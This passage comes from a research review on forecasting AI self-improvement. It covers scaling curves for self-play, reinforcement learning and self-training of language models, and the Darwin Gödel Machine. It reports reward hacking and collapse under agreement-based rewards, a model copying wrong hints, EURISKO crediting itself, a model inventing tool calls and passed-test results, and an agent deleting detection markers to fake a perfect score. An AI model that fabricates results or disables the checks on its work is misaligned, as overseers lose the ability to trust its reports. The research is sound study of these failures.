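| 1 million | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 1 trillion | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The first thousandfold increase in data lowers the limit by 30%, while a further millionfold increase lowers it by only 16%. The law is smooth, but it approaches a ceiling very slowly.

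The proof needs strong assumptions. One representation must suit all the tasks, and the meta-training tasks must cover the range of possible tasks fairly evenly. The number of meta-training tasks must also grow slowly as *m* grows. The error from using too simple a model must fall as a power law as the model gets more complex, and the noise in the data must rarely be extreme. The most demanding assumption limits the variety of representations the method can choose from in two ways. Fukuchi and colleagues call it an important open problem to construct a class that meets both limits, so nobody yet knows of a practical system to which the theorem applies. Their experiments loosely support the idea behind the theorem. When they added a penalty for complexity to existing meta-learning methods, those methods learned new tasks from fewer examples.

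The theorem is also consistent with the jump near 6,000 tasks. It concerns the number of examples per task, while the jump came from increasing the number of tasks. And it sets only an upper limit on the error, so the error could still drop suddenly while staying below that limit.

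## Whether self-play and reinforcement learning follow predictable curves

Some gains from meta-learning came in jumps, but those from self-play in board games have mostly followed regular curves. The evidence is more mixed for reinforcement learning of language models. A curve fitted to the first half of a long run can predict the second half well, but the early part of a run gives little indication of where performance will level off.

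### How a player becomes its own stronger opponent

AlphaZero starts with a neural network that plays at random, then repeats four steps:

1. For each position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who will win.
2. A tree search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays both sides of many games this way, recording the search's choices and each game's result.
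4. The network trains to predict those choices and results. It now plays better without the search, and the next search starts from better estimates.

The search makes the loop climb, because it gives the network something better than its own play to imitate.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how quickly players trained through self-play improve at Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The compute limit rose with board size, from 10^12 operations on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest. Jones set the top of the rating scale at the level of a program that plays perfectly on these boards.

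With very little compute, even the best players played no better than random. With more, their ratings rose by 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

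When Jones fitted these curves only to small boards, they accurately predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank exponentially as he added boards to the fit. He saw no spikes in strength, though he had wondered whether they would occur when a network discovered some key insight. He cautions that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

The smooth curve joins the best players from many runs. Each run followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off, and Jones had to supply a larger network to go further. Every extra 500 rating points took ten times as much total compute. Stronger opponents kept the player learning, but at a constant rate of computing, its rating would have risen more and more slowly. This fits the steady-curve view, in which each doubling of inputs brings the same gain (here about 150 points).

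### Other games, and one that broke the trend

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) tested about 2,000 AlphaZero players of Connect Four and Pentago, using networks with layers 4 to 256 neurons wide. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. In Connect Four, they also rose linearly with the logarithm of network size until players came within ten points of a perfect opponent's rating.

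Their exponents imply a slope of about 220 points per tenfold increase in compute in both games, less than half of what Jones found in Hex. The reason is unclear, but it may lie in the games or in the shape of the networks. A forecaster could therefore have used the Hex results to predict the shape of the curve in these games, but not its slope.

Neumann and Gros also worked out the best network size for a given compute budget. Playing strength grew as the 0.88 power of network size when compute was plentiful, and as the 0.55 power of compute when the network was the best size for that compute. The best size should therefore grow as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network should be about four times larger. Their players matched this prediction. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model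 size, batch size and learning rate also follow power laws in training compute.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fall far below the line when the rule is extended to them. Their networks may have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. Alternatively, the rule may not carry over to these systems, because chess and Go are much larger games and the systems use a different type of network. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

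The trend failed in Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits. Small and medium networks followed the usual line, but the largest scored well below smaller ones, even though a large network can represent every strategy that a small one can. Neumann and Gros suspect the input format, because Oware's network receives seed counts while the other games use yes-or-no values. They had seen large networks fail in the same way on a toy problem, where the failure disappeared once each new network had to beat the current one before it could generate games. The Oware failure was therefore probably a training fault rather than a limit on what large networks can achieve, but a forecast based on the smaller networks would still have been wrong.

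Predictability also depended on the measure. On Connect Four positions labelled by a perfect solver, the networks' error in predicting the winner hardly changed with size, and rose again for larger networks. Playing strength improved along a smooth curve over the same range of sizes, so a forecaster tracking the prediction error would have missed nearly all of the progress.

### What games have that other tasks lack

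Board games suit self-improvement unusually well. The rules decide who won, so the verifier is always correct. Generating new positions takes only compute, and the opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the task gets harder as the player improves. For small games, a solver can also determine the best possible performance exactly.

Language models in reinforcement learning have only some of these advantages. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the model's answers very accurately, though this is harder when models judge their own answers. But the problems usually come from a fixed collection. Training favours attempts that score above the average for their problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt or on none. As the model improves, someone has to supply harder problems, whereas self-play provides better opponents automatically.

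### An S-shaped curve for language models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the first large study of how far such training can be forecast, using over 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 problems and regularly measured the share of attempts at these that the model got right. After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, this pass rate followed the curve

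*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*),

where *C* is compute and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Khatri and colleagues' longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645, and one fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. Three repeats of a shorter run produced ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the difference is within the variation between runs. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and it closely matched the results up to 45,000.

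These tests do require extrapolation, but they are easier than the GPU-hours suggest. The published parameters show how much of its eventual gain each model had already made when the fitting stopped.

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to | Share of eventual gain when fit ended | Share when check ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, standard batch | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
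| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 8 billion weights, large batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |

In each case the model had made at least nine-tenths of its gain before the forecast began. The tests therefore show that performance keeps following the predicted curve as it flattens, but not that anyone could have predicted the ceiling while the model was still improving quickly. The twofold or threefold increase in compute is also small compared with the increases that laboratories make. OpenAI, for example, used over ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

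The estimated ceiling also depended on the type of curve. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours (again leaving out the start) put it at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out all of the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 0.74, while the S-curve's estimate stayed at 0.645. Khatri and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer the S-curve. They defend that choice partly with the run they use to test it, so a new test by someone else is stronger evidence.

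### Two ceilings, one set of early results

Even when the type of curve is right, early results may fit very different ceilings. Suppose two models start with a pass rate of 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, with *C*ₘ = 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1. The second has a ceiling of 80%, with *C*ₘ = 9,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 0.85.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling of 60% | Pass rate, ceiling of 80% |
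|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% | 40.1% |
| 8,000 | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| 16,000 | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| 64,000 | 57.6% | 70.5% |
| 256,000 | 59.4% | 76.7% |

The curves differ by at most 0.3 points up to 4,000 GPU-hours. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance alone can shift a measured pass rate by about 0.4 points, so nobody could tell from these results which curve a model was on. The curves separate only after the first model has made half of its total gain, and by 256,000 GPU-hours they are 17 points apart.

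A straight line against the logarithm of compute does nearly as well at first. Fitted to the first three points of the 60% column, it accounts for over 99% of their variation. It predicts 51.8% at 16,000 GPU-hours, which is almost exactly right, but 76% at 256,000, which is more than 16 points too high. A curve can therefore fit closely and predict accurately at four times the compute while being badly wrong about the ceiling.

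*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how a model's size before reinforcement learning affects how much it gains from that training. The runs were too short to determine the ceiling, so the study fits only the part of the curve before it flattens. The fitted slope depends on where the model is on its curve, because gains per doubling of compute are small near the start, largest in the middle, and small again near the ceiling. Comparing two models' slopes can therefore mislead if one model is further along its curve.

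*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) observes that the plateau usually appears far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford, so several groups now fit the straight line instead. It tested both the straight line and the curve with a plateau, and each accounted for over 99% of the variation on average. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. These results support Khatri and colleagues on short forecasts in mathematics, but don't show which curve would be more accurate for longer ones.

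The weights also change in a regular way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) broke down the total change in a model's weights and found that the largest component accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. That component grew linearly during training, so it could be predicted from early checkpoints. Jumping ahead to the predicted weights made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance. This is evidence against hidden jumps, at least within a single run of ordinary length.

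### Moving the ceiling or only reaching it sooner

A forecaster needs to know what can move a ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tested many design choices one at a time. Some mainly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling, including how to scale the rewards, how to average the errors over solutions, and whether the model generates new solutions while it trains on earlier ones.

Other choices raised the ceiling. Replacing DAPO, a popular training objective, with either of two newer ones raised it by a large margin. Computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by reducing slight differences between the probabilities computed by the software that wrote the solutions and the software that trained on them. The finished recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61. Either longer solutions or larger batches raised it to 0.645, and switching to Llama 4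 Scout raised it to 0.71.

Longer solutions and larger batches also slowed early progress, so someone who chose the settings that were ahead after a few thousand GPU-hours would have picked those with the lower performance ceiling.

These effects depend on each other. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, every ceiling stayed within their margin of 0.02, even when they went back to the less precise numbers or to DAPO. The precise numbers still helped Llama 4 Scout. So a choice that moves the ceiling in one recipe may not move it in another, and a forecaster can't add up the effects from separate experiments.

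The results partly support the ceiling view. With the model and problems fixed, each loop flattened, and it improved further only after people changed something. According to that view, the change should be new information or a better verifier, but in one case it was more precise arithmetic. The early ceiling in that case came from a numerical fault, much like the one that probably held back the large Oware networks.

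The curve also applies only while training stays stable. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing number of solutions exceeded the length limit. In runs with the standard batch size, training typically broke down once 10 to 15% of solutions exceeded it. Tracking that share gives warning of a breakdown that may not show in the pass rate alone.

The curve describes the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, which might not track performance elsewhere. Larger gains on the held-out problems generally went with larger gains on a mathematics competition. With small batches, though, the pass rate kept improving after results on outside benchmarks had stalled.

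### Traits that spread unrewarded

A pass rate reveals nothing about how a model gets its answers, and training can change that too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and one training step makes each right answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely. If 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones have a confident tone, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 51% in that step, although the reward ignores tone. In general, the change in a trait's average level is

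ΔT = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

where *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer and *ω* is the factor by which training changes that answer's probability.

The test used a language model with half a billion weights, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model came to follow almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely matched this change. A model that only copied hints that were right 90% of the time would score 90% in training, so its reward curve would look excellent.

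The equation is of limited use for forecasting because *ω* compares the model before and after a step. It can explain a change that has just happened, but long-range prediction requires a theory of which traits will keep correlating with reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

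*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes a model more likely to start reasoning about how to earn reward. A likely reason is that a model can use the skill of working out what the grader rewards on every task, while a trick for one kind of problem helps only with that kind. In the toy model, the rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. This threshold follows a scaling law that is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which training amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded strategies the model already favoured. Two models could therefore follow the same performance curve and end up favouring different strategies.

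## Whether models trained on their own outputs keep improving

When a program can check a model's answers, the model's performance during reinforcement learning tends to follow an S-shaped curve to a ceiling. The performance of a model that judges its own answers also levels off, often within two or three rounds of training, and in some experiments it then gets worse.

### One round of self-training

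In each round, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier (often the same model with a different prompt) judges them, and the model trains on those that pass or learns to prefer them to those that fail. STaR (2022) ran 16 rounds on an arithmetic task and kept only the reasoning that led to the known right answer. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) ran three rounds in which the model graded its own answers.

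Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and when it judges them, it accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 67% of the resulting training data is right. If the model learns to imitate that data, its accuracy rises from 50% to 67%.

The gain from the next round depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are random and equally common every time, a second round takes accuracy to 80% and a third to 89%. But if the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, those are the only wrong answers left after one round, so they all pass again and accuracy stays at 67%. A model that judges its own work is probably closer to the second case, because whatever led it to a wrong answer may also lead it to accept that answer.

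### The gap between producing and checking

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure how much a model could gain from judging its own answers. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers, which is 17 points in the first round of the example. They also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain still possible. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, but if checking removed half of its mistakes, its relative gap would be 50%.

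Qwen, Llama and Yi models gave 128 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). When the models explained their verdicts on the answers and scored them out of ten, the relative gap rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. For the smallest models, such as Qwen-2 with half a billion weights, nearly all methods of checking brought no gain.

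A forecaster could use this line to estimate how much a larger model in the same family would gain from checking its own mathematics. The line is much less help with other tasks. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the gap was close to zero for Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion weights. The model with 72 billion weights solved only 9% of the puzzles, but filtering its answers added 17 points. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the smaller models, although the change may be more gradual than it looks, since the 72-billion-weight model is about ten times the size of the 7-billion one. Computer science theory was no guide either, because most models could not check a Sudoku well enough to benefit, even though checking one is far easier than solving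 it. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen many examples of mathematics being checked in pretraining, but few of Sudoku being checked.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of the loop, at a similar pace for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. At the two smallest sizes, part of the first round's gain came from learning the required answer format, not from better reasoning. Single attempts became more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell, probably because the models failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones. The shrinking gap fits the ceiling view's argument that a closed loop gains no new information.

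### Two equations and a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this idea into a formula for the whole course of training. They measure the model's uncertainty, which is higher when the model considers an answer less probable. *U*ₛ, the solver's uncertainty, is the average for ordinary answers. *U*ᵥ, the verifier's uncertainty, is the average for the best of 16 answers, which the model picks itself. Lower uncertainty stands for greater capability. The difference between the two, *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ, drives both down:

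d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −*α*(*kG* − *b*)

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −*β*(*kG* − *b*)

Here *t* counts passes through the training questions. The constants *k* and *b* set how strongly the gap drives progress, while *α* and *β* set how fast the solver and the verifier respond. The solver responds faster (*α* > *β*), so it catches up. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d*G*/d*t* = −(*α* − *β*)(*kG* − *b*).

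The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards *b*/*k*, where progress stops. Putting this back into the first equation gives the solver's path,

*U*ₛ(*t*) = *L* + *D*e^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*),

where *D* = *α*(*G*₀ − *b*/*k*)/(*α* − *β*) is the total improvement, *G*₀ is the gap at the start, and *L* = *U*ₛ(0) − *D* is the limit. If *b* is small, a model with twice the starting gap will improve about twice as much in total.

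Suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 80, with *α* = 0.6, *β* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *b* = 2. The solver then improves by 0.6 × 18 / 0.4 = 27 in total, to a limit of 73. Each pass covers about a third of the remaining distance.

| Passes through the questions | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 14.1 |
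| 2 | 85.1 | 75.0 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 72.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 71.2 | 2.3 |
| Limit | 73.0 | 71.0 | 2.0 |

Sun and colleagues trained small Phi and Llama models on mathematics for ten passes. The accuracy of one model, Phi-4-mini, rose from 30% to 44% on MATH. Exponential curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in uncertainty, but the team fitted each curve to all ten passes, so the fits do not show whether the early passes would have predicted the limit.

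The example suggests that forecasting the limit from early measurements would be difficult. Three evenly spaced measurements determine the limit of an exponential curve. The exact values after 0, 1 and 2 passes give the correct limit of 73, but an error of only 0.5 in the middle value changes the estimate to 64 or 78. With measurements after 0, 5 and 10 passes, the same error changes the estimate by only 0.2, but by then the solver has almost reached its limit, so there is little left to forecast.

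Even a precise forecast of a model's uncertainty may not predict its accuracy. When two of the Phi models trained on MATH, their accuracy began to fall after several passes while their uncertainty kept falling, so they may have been growing more confident in wrong answers.

The equations also cover outside help, which they treat as an improvement to the verifier, and they predict that its timing should hardly matter. To test this, Sun and colleagues added 3,000 answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, at the start, gradually, or in the eighth pass. After 12 passes, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on MATH was between 45.8% and 46.6% in all three cases. The added answers helped only when they were better than those the model could select itself. On GSM8K they were not, and a Llama model ended with slightly lower accuracy than it had without them.

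### Easy puzzles, hard puzzles and an answer key

A more demanding test compares a model that judges itself with the same model using an answer key. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from the characters' statements, and each extra character makes the puzzle harder.

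The models, from Google's Gemma 3 family, trained only on puzzles with two or three characters and were tested on puzzles with two to eight. Each model wrote eight solutions to a puzzle and judged each one 16 times. A solution counted as right or wrong only if enough of the verdicts agreed, and the model then trained to prefer the solutions it had judged right.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy before training | After one round, judging itself | After one round with an answer key |
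|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The middle model improved by 31.2% in relative terms. The smallest gained only 0.6 points, and even that gain is doubtful, because its accuracy fell with three of the four agreement thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried.

They estimate that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. This estimate is rough because none of the three Gemma models started between 8% and 31%. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights started at 17% and still gained two percentage points. The smallest Gemma model's main weakness was rejecting too many right answers. In a sample of 100 solutions, half of them right, it accepted only 32% of the right ones, compared with 52% for the middle model.

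Two more rounds raised the middle model's accuracy on the puzzles to 43.3% and then 44.1%. Its gains of 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points shrank by a roughly constant factor, as the solver-verifier equations imply, and correspond to a feedback strength of about 0.3. After two rounds, a forecaster who assumed that the third gain would shrink by the same factor as the second would have predicted 44.0%. When the same model trained on mathematics problems, this method would have predicted a third-round score of 78.4% on the MATH500 test, and the actual score was 78.3%. The forecasts were this close partly by luck, because repeated tests of one model differ by more than the forecast errors. Each round's puzzle score is also the best of four settings, and in round three the other three settings lowered accuracy.

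Skill at easy puzzles carried over to harder ones to a limited extent. On puzzles with six to eight characters, the middle model's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 17.5% and then 20.3%, before slipping to 19.7%. When the third round used an answer key instead of the model's own verdicts, accuracy reached 25.0% on these hard puzzles and 52.6% on all puzzles. As the ceiling view predicts, gains levelled off when the model judged its own answers and resumed with a better verifier.

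The model's success rate over many attempts can roughly indicate, before training, how high its single-attempt accuracy could go. Given 32 tries, the middle model solved 78% of the puzzles before training and 79% after three rounds, so training mostly made it more likely to give answers it could already find occasionally. A forecaster who knew the first figure would have had good reason to doubt that self-judging could raise single-attempt accuracy beyond about 78%.

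Qi and colleagues also let the models revise solutions in response to their own criticism. The largest model reached 52.8% this way, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with the answer key, while the smallest gained nothing. In 100 examples, one round of revision led the middle model to correct 27 wrong solutions but also to make 12 right ones wrong.

### When smaller models gain more

In *UCoder*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite relation between size and gain. Their models write their own programming problems, with about 100 tests and 128 candidate solutions for each. The system runs every solution on every test and groups the solutions that pass and fail the same tests. The largest group of working solutions is probably correct, because correct solutions behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. The model trains on one solution from that group.

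Wu and colleagues ran six rounds with Qwen models of three sizes, after an initial round of training (round 0). The table gives scores on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

| Model size (weights) | Original model | Round 0 | Best round overall | Gain since round 0 | Gain over original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 76.9% | 72.0% | 85.2% (round 6) | 13.2 | 8.3 |
| 14 billion | 81.0% | 75.9% | 86.5% (round 5) | 10.6 | 5.5 |
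| 32 billion | 83.0% | 86.2% | 89.7% (round 4) | 3.5 | 6.7 |

Measured from round 0, smaller models gained far more. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models are capable of more than they reliably produce, so they benefit most from reinforcing their right answers. But the pattern depends on the starting point. Round 0 lowered the MBPP scores of the two smaller models, so part of their later gain only made up for that drop. On HumanEval, another set of Python problems, the gains over the original models were 22, 24 and 23 points, with no clear relation to size. Comparisons with the original models are rough, since those models may have been tested with different prompts.

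The fall in the best number of rounds, from six to four, is also weak evidence. Six was the last round tried, so the smallest model might have kept improving. The scores also vary a lot between rounds. On FullStackBench, a broader programming test, the smallest model scored 48% after round 1, 40% after each of the next three rounds, and 50% after round 5. A forecaster watching rounds 2 to 4 would have concluded that the loop had failed. The published scores for rounds 2 and 4 are identical on all ten measures, which looks like a copying error.

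### What size leaves out

The two studies probably differ mainly because they check answers differently. UCoder runs the programs, which is equally accurate for every model. In the puzzle study, a small model is poor at both solving puzzles and judging answers. When Song and colleagues varied solver and verifier separately, they found that stronger verifiers widened the gap and stronger solvers narrowed it. If checking is about equally good for every model, smaller models should therefore gain more, because they make more mistakes that are easy to catch. UCoder only partly meets this condition, since the models write the tests themselves.

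Both studies also show gains shrinking among the larger models. In the puzzle study, the gain fell from 9.7 points for the middle model to 3.6 for the largest. Both sets of results could fit a single hump-shaped curve, in which very small models gain little, middling ones gain the most, and strong ones have little left to gain. UCoder's smallest model had already trained heavily on code, so it may have started past the peak.

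Better checking alone would not have let the smallest Gemma model catch up, because even with an answer key it gained only 4.7 points, compared with 15.6 for the middle one. A curve based on model size alone could point in the wrong direction, so a forecast needs at least three measurements: how often the model is right, how well the verifier tells right answers from wrong ones, and how much a perfect verifier would add.

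### Models that invent their own tasks

UCoder's models write their own problems, so nobody has to supply harder ones as the models improve. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, works much like self-play. The model proposes a coding task, and a program runs the code to check that the task is valid. The model then tries to solve it, and the program checks the answer. Nobody supplies questions or answers, but the program provides a reliable check from outside the model.

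R-Zero, also from 2025, works without an external check on its answers. It makes two copies of a model and rewards the first for writing questions that the second answers inconsistently. The second copy trains on its own most common answer to each question. Rewarding inconsistency keeps the questions challenging, but it also makes the most common answer less trustworthy.

Forecasters cannot rely on a fixed minimum model size for either system. According to Qi and colleagues, R-Zero and similar methods have improved models with as few as 1.5 to 3 billion weights. But skill at tasks a model invents may not carry over to other tasks. Two 7-billion-weight models trained with Absolute Zero scored 5% and 8.5% on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, while a standard Qwen model of the same size scored 18%. The Absolute Zero models started from versions that had not learned to follow instructions, so the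 gap does not show that the training made them worse.

Inventing tasks does not remove the ceiling either: in the run by Wang and colleagues, accuracy peaked in round 4 of 15.

### When agreement becomes the reward

Using agreement as a reward in reinforcement learning is riskier than using it to filter answers once, because the model can increase its reward by repeating the same answer, whether or not it is right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model with 3 billion weights that was trained on science questions and got full reward when all its answers to a question matched. By step 846, it was answering 0 to completely different questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer.

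*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, even with careful tuning. The type of failure depended on the reward. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35%, but a hundred-token answer has less than 0.003%, so the model learned to write very short answers. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because the next token is easy to predict in repetitive text. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade and did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

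A forecaster may therefore be able to predict how a loop will fail from its reward formula, but predicting when is harder. The reward curve doesn't show that failure is near, because it rises to its maximum as the model's answers become useless. The agreement rate may be more informative. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and its answers converged much faster when majority voting set the reward than when an answer key did.

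*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, calls methods based on consistency useful but fragile, especially when a model makes the same mistake in many of its attempts. It recommends combining the model's own judgement with outside checks. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not yet settled when training without an answer key works. Some reported gains may have other causes, such as test questions leaking into the training data. Testing the model on a small set of questions with trusted answers, kept out of training, would show whether accuracy was rising along with agreement among the model's answers.

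## What happens when agents rewrite their own code or search for better algorithms

Some systems train a model on its own outputs, which changes its weights. Others leave the weights alone and improve the program around the model, or search for better ways to train the next model. These other systems have made their clearest gains on tasks where a computer can score every attempt.

### From proofs to tests

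EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, wrote a rule for itself that soon had nearly the highest value the program could assign. Lenat found that the rule looked for other valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of problem still occurs in self-improving systems.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is stricter, because it must prove that a change helps before making it. The proof protects against changes that did well in a few tests by chance, but not against a badly chosen goal.

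Nobody can prove in advance that a change will improve an agent built on a language model. A tool for running tests might help one agent and confuse another, depending on how their models were trained, and no known theory predicts which. Later systems therefore make the change and measure the result. This is practical, but a system can keep a harmful change that scores well by luck.

### Inside the Darwin Gödel Machine

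The best-known system of this kind comes from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature.
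3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that solves half the tasks is at first about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them. After it has produced nine working agents, the two are almost equally likely. Weak agents thus keep some chance of producing a strong one. The line that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent.

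After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Useful changes included editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

### How much self-modification added

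Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent so far as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

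The third row is the most relevant to whether gains compound. With an editor that never improved, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so at most 11 of the full system's 30 points depended on better agents making better edits. Other evidence suggests that the editing did improve, since 51% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit.

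The 11-point difference is uncertain. On 200 tasks, chance alone typically moves a score near 50% by three or four points. The full run also cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison doesn't hold spending fixed.

The final score also suggests that the underlying model limits how much an agent can gain by modifying itself. The best human-designed open-source agent with a verified score got 51% on the same 200 tasks with the same model, so two weeks of self-modification roughly matched what people had already achieved. When Zhang and colleagues switched the finished agent to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%.

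The size of the gain varied greatly with the model. On SWE-bench, the evolved program added 40 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 10 for o3-mini. The program evolved on Polyglot added only about one point on that benchmark when Zhang and colleagues switched it from o3-mini to either of two Claude models. They count this as evidence that the improvements carry over, but a forecast of similar gains after the switch would have been far too high.

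### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in the model. When given very long inputs, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, they added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

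One agent earned the maximum score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, but it hadn't fixed the fault. It had removed the markers that the check needed to detect it. Another agent reached 1.67 with genuine improvements. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers, and they saw more gaming when the code was visible. Anyone forecasting from the scores alone would have mistaken the fake solution for the run's best result.

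### Successors, and the missing test

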